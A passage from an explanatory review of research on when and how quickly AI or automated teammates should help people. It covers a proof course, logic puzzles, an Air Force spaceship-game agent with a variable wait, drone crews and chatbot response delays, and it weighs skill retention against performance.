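*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) varied when students in a mathematical proof course got access to an AI support system. The early group scored higher on homework while only they had access, for example 100.5 against 95.9 on one assignment. On the next exam, which students took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the late group 71.5. After adjustment for an earlier exam, the results are compatible with an effect of early access anywhere from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7. Early access therefore raised exam scores little or not at all, and may have lowered them.

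Performance with AI is also a poor guide to what people can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had never asked solved 3.86. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. But the helped group solved puzzles faster with AI than it later did alone, while the others improved with practice. An employer who judged both groups by their rates in the middle of the study would have overestimated how fast the helped group could later work alone and underestimated the others.

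Trying a problem before getting AI help may preserve some of the benefit for learning. Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and others in which a language model's explanations improved later test results most when students had attempted the problems first.

*Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) offers a mathematical model of why this might happen. It compares giving people the same amount of help in the first or second half of a learning period. In the model, help makes people settle on particular methods, while independent work gives them a wider range of alternatives. Early help narrows their thinking more than late help if they would have found alternatives quickly and settled habits fade slowly. If habits fade quickly, late help can narrow their thinking more because it is more recent. No data support the model yet, but it predicts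 which tasks should show an effect of timing.

The value of assessing an emergency before seeing the AI's opinion depends on whether the person will ever have to work without the system. A resident following one evacuation route needs only a correct answer in time, but a control-room operator may have to manage when the software stops, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. An emergency centre could have its staff assess situations before seeing the AI's opinion during quiet shifts and exercises. When there is little time to act, it could show them the opinion first.

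Switching between early and late AI help may be difficult. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, each person worked some periods with timers and some without. After working with timers, people kept up the faster pace without them. Staff might likewise rush their own assessments on the next quiet shift after an emergency, even when the software allows plenty of time.

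## An automated teammate that waits before acting

Some automated systems do a task themselves if nobody else has done it within a set time. The length of that wait helps determine who does the work. Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology measured this effect with a tablet game about spaceships. An automated agent, a program that acts without being told to, took over any ship the player had left alone for too long.

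### The spaceship game

*Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, by Goodman, Miller and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 36 people played five-minute games. Players sent coloured ships to planets of the same colour by drawing lines on the screen with a finger. They gained points when a ship reached its planet or picked up a bonus on the way, and lost points when ships collided or crossed a no-fly zone. A new ship appeared every 2 seconds, for a total of 150 per game.

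People played some games alone and others with an agent that drew a straight line to the correct planet for any ship the player had left untouched for 2 seconds. The agent ignored other ships, bonuses and no-fly zones, but players could redraw its routes at any time.

The researchers expected players to draw as many routes as they could and leave the rest to the agent. People playing alone started routes for 126 ships, so players with the agent should have left it about 24.

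| Average per game | Alone | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Routes the player started | 126 | 23 |
| Routes the agent started | – | 127 |
| Routes the player redrew | 22 | 44 |
| Score | 5,802 | 8,043 |

The agent did most of the work, and the players handled about as many ships as the researchers had expected the agent to handle. Players drew 67 lines per game instead of 148, and two-thirds of the 67 were corrections. The score rose 39%, even though the agent's routes were cruder than a person's.

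The players became supervisors without being told to. They needed an average of 2.6 seconds to choose a ship and draw its route, so with a new ship every 2 seconds they kept falling behind. The agent, with its 2-second wait, kept up. Once players learned that it would handle the next ship anyway, they could spend their time on what it couldn't do, such as steering ships away from collisions and through bonuses.

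Comparing playing alone with playing with an agent cannot separate the effect of the wait from the effect of having an agent. To separate the two, researchers have to vary the wait and keep the agent otherwise the same.

### Slowing the agent down

Goodman and colleagues first did this in a simulation, with 100 games at each of six waits between 0.1 and 11.6 seconds. When the agent was about as fast as the player or faster, the simulated players started between 2% and 20% of the routes. At longer waits, they started between 50% and 95%.

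The score fell as the agent waited longer before acting, with the sharpest drop, 10%, when the wait increased from 5.6 to 8.6 seconds. Estimated workload rose by 7% when the wait increased from 2.6 to 5.6 seconds, and by another 5% when it increased to 8.6 seconds.

The increase in human involvement was largely built into the simulation. The researchers had no data on how delay affects reliance, so they assumed that each extra second made players about 10.6 percentage points less likely to leave a ship to the agent. This rule makes simulated players do more as the agent slows, regardless of how real players would behave.

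The researchers also made the assumed effect 10% stronger or weaker, which made little difference except near 8.6 seconds. This test could not show that the effect exists. Their comparison with real games could not show it either, because it covered only the 2-second wait and used the experiment that had supplied the simulation's data.

*Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams* (Goodman, 2016) then tested the prediction with 20 volunteers, who each played three games at each of five wait times.

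| Agent's wait | Who started the routes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The agent started all of them |
| 2.6 seconds | The agent started 86% |
| 5.6 seconds | The player started slightly more than the agent |
| 8.6 seconds | The player started almost all |
| 11.6 seconds | The player started almost all |

The average score fell by about 247 points for each extra second the agent waited, up to 8.6 seconds, for a total loss of about 2,100 points. It then levelled off, presumably because the agent had almost nothing left to do. Players also reported more workload as the wait grew from 0.1 to 5.6 seconds. The simulation overestimated scores at every wait, but it closely predicted how people and the agent would divide the routes.

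The agent, the ships and the rules were the same throughout, so this experiment shows that the wait alone can shift people from drawing routes to correcting them. Goodman describes the players as supervisors when the waits were short and as near-equals of the agent when the wait was 5.6 seconds. But the players always had the final say, because the agent could not redraw a route.

A short wait encouraged people to supervise the agent but did not force them to. A few people preferred to play without the agent, and at the 2.6-second wait they started 75 routes while it started 74. Even these people scored best at the two shortest waits.

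Players also seemed to rely on the agent more with experience. They started 10 to 15 fewer routes per game later in the experiment than early on, although this trend was not statistically significant. The experiment involved only 75 minutes of play, so it cannot show how far reliance would grow over months of work.

### An agent that adjusts its wait

How long an automated teammate should wait may depend on how busy the period is. In *Assessing Artificial Agent Response Time Effects on Human-Agent Teams*, Canzonetta (2019) designed an agent that waited less when ships came quickly and more when they came slowly.

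Fourteen people first played short games with different waits and different intervals between ships. Canzonetta used their results to calculate which wait should give the highest score at each interval, provided that the workload stayed moderate and players drew at least one route for every five ships. No wait met both conditions when ships came more than 3 seconds apart, so Canzonetta extrapolated from shorter intervals.

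Another 32 people then played two 15-minute games, one with this adaptive agent and one with an agent that always waited 2.6 seconds. The table shows the wait the rule gives for each pace and how the two agents compared.

| A ship appears every | Adaptive agent's wait | Score | Routes people drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 seconds | 1.1 seconds | Higher | Fewer |
| 2.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds | No significant difference | More |
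| 3.4 seconds | 6.1 seconds | Lower | More |

Scores over the whole game did not differ significantly with the two agents, and players reported more workload with the adaptive one. Twenty-five of the 32 players preferred the fixed agent, and 13 of those 25 players called it "predictable," "consistent," or something similar.

Canzonetta told half the players how the adaptive agent set its wait, but this made almost no difference to their preference. The players who got the explanation also scored lower than the others, perhaps because the three best players happened to be in the other group. Even players who knew the rule couldn't tell exactly when the agent would act, because they still had to judge the pace of the ships. A countdown beside each ship would be more useful than an explanation beforehand.

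The result at 2.6 seconds is surprising because the two agents waited almost equally long, yet people still drew more routes with the adaptive one. Canzonetta suggests that the adaptive agent's long waits in quiet periods left people more involved when the pace picked up. If so, a slow agent could have benefits that last after it speeds up. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, so it remains a guess.

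The length of the wait does not always affect the score. In *Variable Timing Effects on Performance and Behavior within Human-Machine Teams*, another study from the institute, Harris found significant changes in workload but no significant effect of agent timing on performance. In Canzonetta's first experiment, the wait was almost uncorrelated with the score, though people drew more routes when the wait was longer.

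The different ranges of waits may explain part of the disagreement. Canzonetta's waits ranged from half to twice the interval between ships, while Goodman's went up to almost six times the interval. A modest delay may change how much work people do without changing the result, as long as they have time to take over the work.

### Drone crews that share information early

In the spaceship game, the agent could do the player's job. In a crew whose members have different information, an automated member often can't do that, but it can still send and request information in good time. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, studied this in simulated drone crews with three members:

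- a navigator, who knows the targets and the flight restrictions
- a pilot, who controls speed and altitude
- a photographer, who needs a speed and altitude that suit the camera and tells the others whether each picture is good

In earlier work, an automated pilot did little to anticipate what its teammates needed. The whole crew then shared less information and adapted less well to changes. When an experimenter played the pilot and sent or requested information ahead of time, the other members communicated better too.

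The 2021 study tested whether a 40-minute training mission could produce a similar improvement. Thirty crews took part, each with two participants and a pilot they believed to be automated. The pilot was an experimenter following a script. In training, the pilot for ten crews waited 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, before sending or requesting missing information. Ten other crews learned that the pilot made mistakes and that they might have to repeat their messages. The last ten had ordinary training.

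All the crews then flew five missions, four of them with failures. Johnson and colleagues measured how well crew members anticipated each other's needs by dividing the number of messages in which they offered information by the number in which they asked for it. A crew with 60 offers and 40 requests would score 1.5.

Crews that had trained with the quicker pilot had a higher ratio than both other groups. They also photographed targets more efficiently than crews with ordinary training and overcame more of the pilot's failures, such as misunderstanding a message.

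However, they did no better with equipment failures, such as a screen that stopped showing flight data, which is where the researchers had expected the training to help. Crews often had to get the missing information from someone who did not normally provide it, and the training had covered only the normal exchange.

The pilot's timing may not explain the whole benefit, because the training slides for these crews also encouraged them to share information. The warning that the pilot made mistakes helped maintain trust, as measured by one of two questionnaires, but did not help crews overcome more failures.

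A quicker pilot led people to contribute more, but a quicker agent in the spaceship game led them to contribute less. This is probably because the pilot's early messages prompted people to do their part, while the agent's early routes did it for them. Designers who want to keep people involved could therefore have a system ask for their contribution sooner and wait longer before acting itself.

### A chatbot that takes longer to answer

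A delay does not necessarily get people to do more. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to complete three short tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some wrote things such as a slogan, while others gave advice, such as whether to take a promotion or a new job. The chatbot began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group.

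The length of the delay had no significant effect on how many messages people sent the chatbot or how much text they copied. The type of task mattered more, with people sending an average of 6.2 messages for writing tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

The delay did affect people's opinions of the answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but this difference could be due to chance, since the researchers compared seven ratings and each comparison added another opportunity for a chance result. The same model wrote the answers for every delay, so better answers probably don't explain the higher ratings.

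Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions. Players in the spaceship game lost points if they waited, but people using the chatbot had no such reason to start without it.

NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* warns that people may trust slower systems too much. The experiment gives little evidence of this, since trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A company could still add a delay to make its chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful than they are.

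### Is a slower agent worth the cost?

Designers of an agent like the one in the spaceship game have to choose how quickly it acts. A fast agent scores more points, but a slower one leaves people with more of the task. Doing more should keep them in practice and aware of the situation in case the agent fails, though it also gives them more work. The aim is to avoid the kind of harm that early advice from a poor algorithm did to the INSEAD teams.

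In Goodman's results, gaining this protection by lengthening the wait from 2 to 5.6 seconds lowers the score by about 890 points per game. If people used to the slower agent scored 3,000 points more when it failed than people used to the fast one, the slower agent would raise the average score only when failures occurred in at least 30% of games. In a power-grid control room, preventing one blackout could be worth thousands of times the daily cost of a slower system, so the slower system might be worthwhile even if failures were very rare.

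People may be able to get practice with a smaller loss of points by playing one game in ten without the agent. They scored about 2,240 points less when playing alone, so this would lower their average score by about 224 points per game, a quarter of the loss from using the slower agent. It would help them keep their skill at drawing routes, but it would not make them more aware of what was happening in the other nine games.

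It is less clear that a slower agent would improve awareness. Players with a fast agent redrew more of its routes than players with a slow one, so they were watching the screen. Goodman and colleagues think people are more likely to lose track of the situation when they have little to do, and a busy five-minute game is a poor test of that. A slower agent could even reduce awareness by overloading people, as happened to the coordinators in the Belgian crisis exercises.

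Goodman and Canzonetta recorded scores, routes and workload, but they did not test what happened when the agent failed. The number of routes someone draws measures how much they are doing, but not how well they understand the situation or could manage alone.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to a fast or a slow agent for several weeks, with both busy and quiet periods. It would then test:

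- whether they can say where the ships are, and which are about to collide, when the screen suddenly goes blank
- how soon they notice that the agent has stopped or is drawing dangerous routes, and how many points they lose before they recover
- how well they play without the agent several weeks later

A third group could use the fast agent but regularly play without it. If people with the slow agent noticed failures sooner and lost fewer points than this group, the slow agent would have a benefit that regular practice without an agent cannot provide. If they did better only than people who always used the fast agent, regular practice would be the easier solution.
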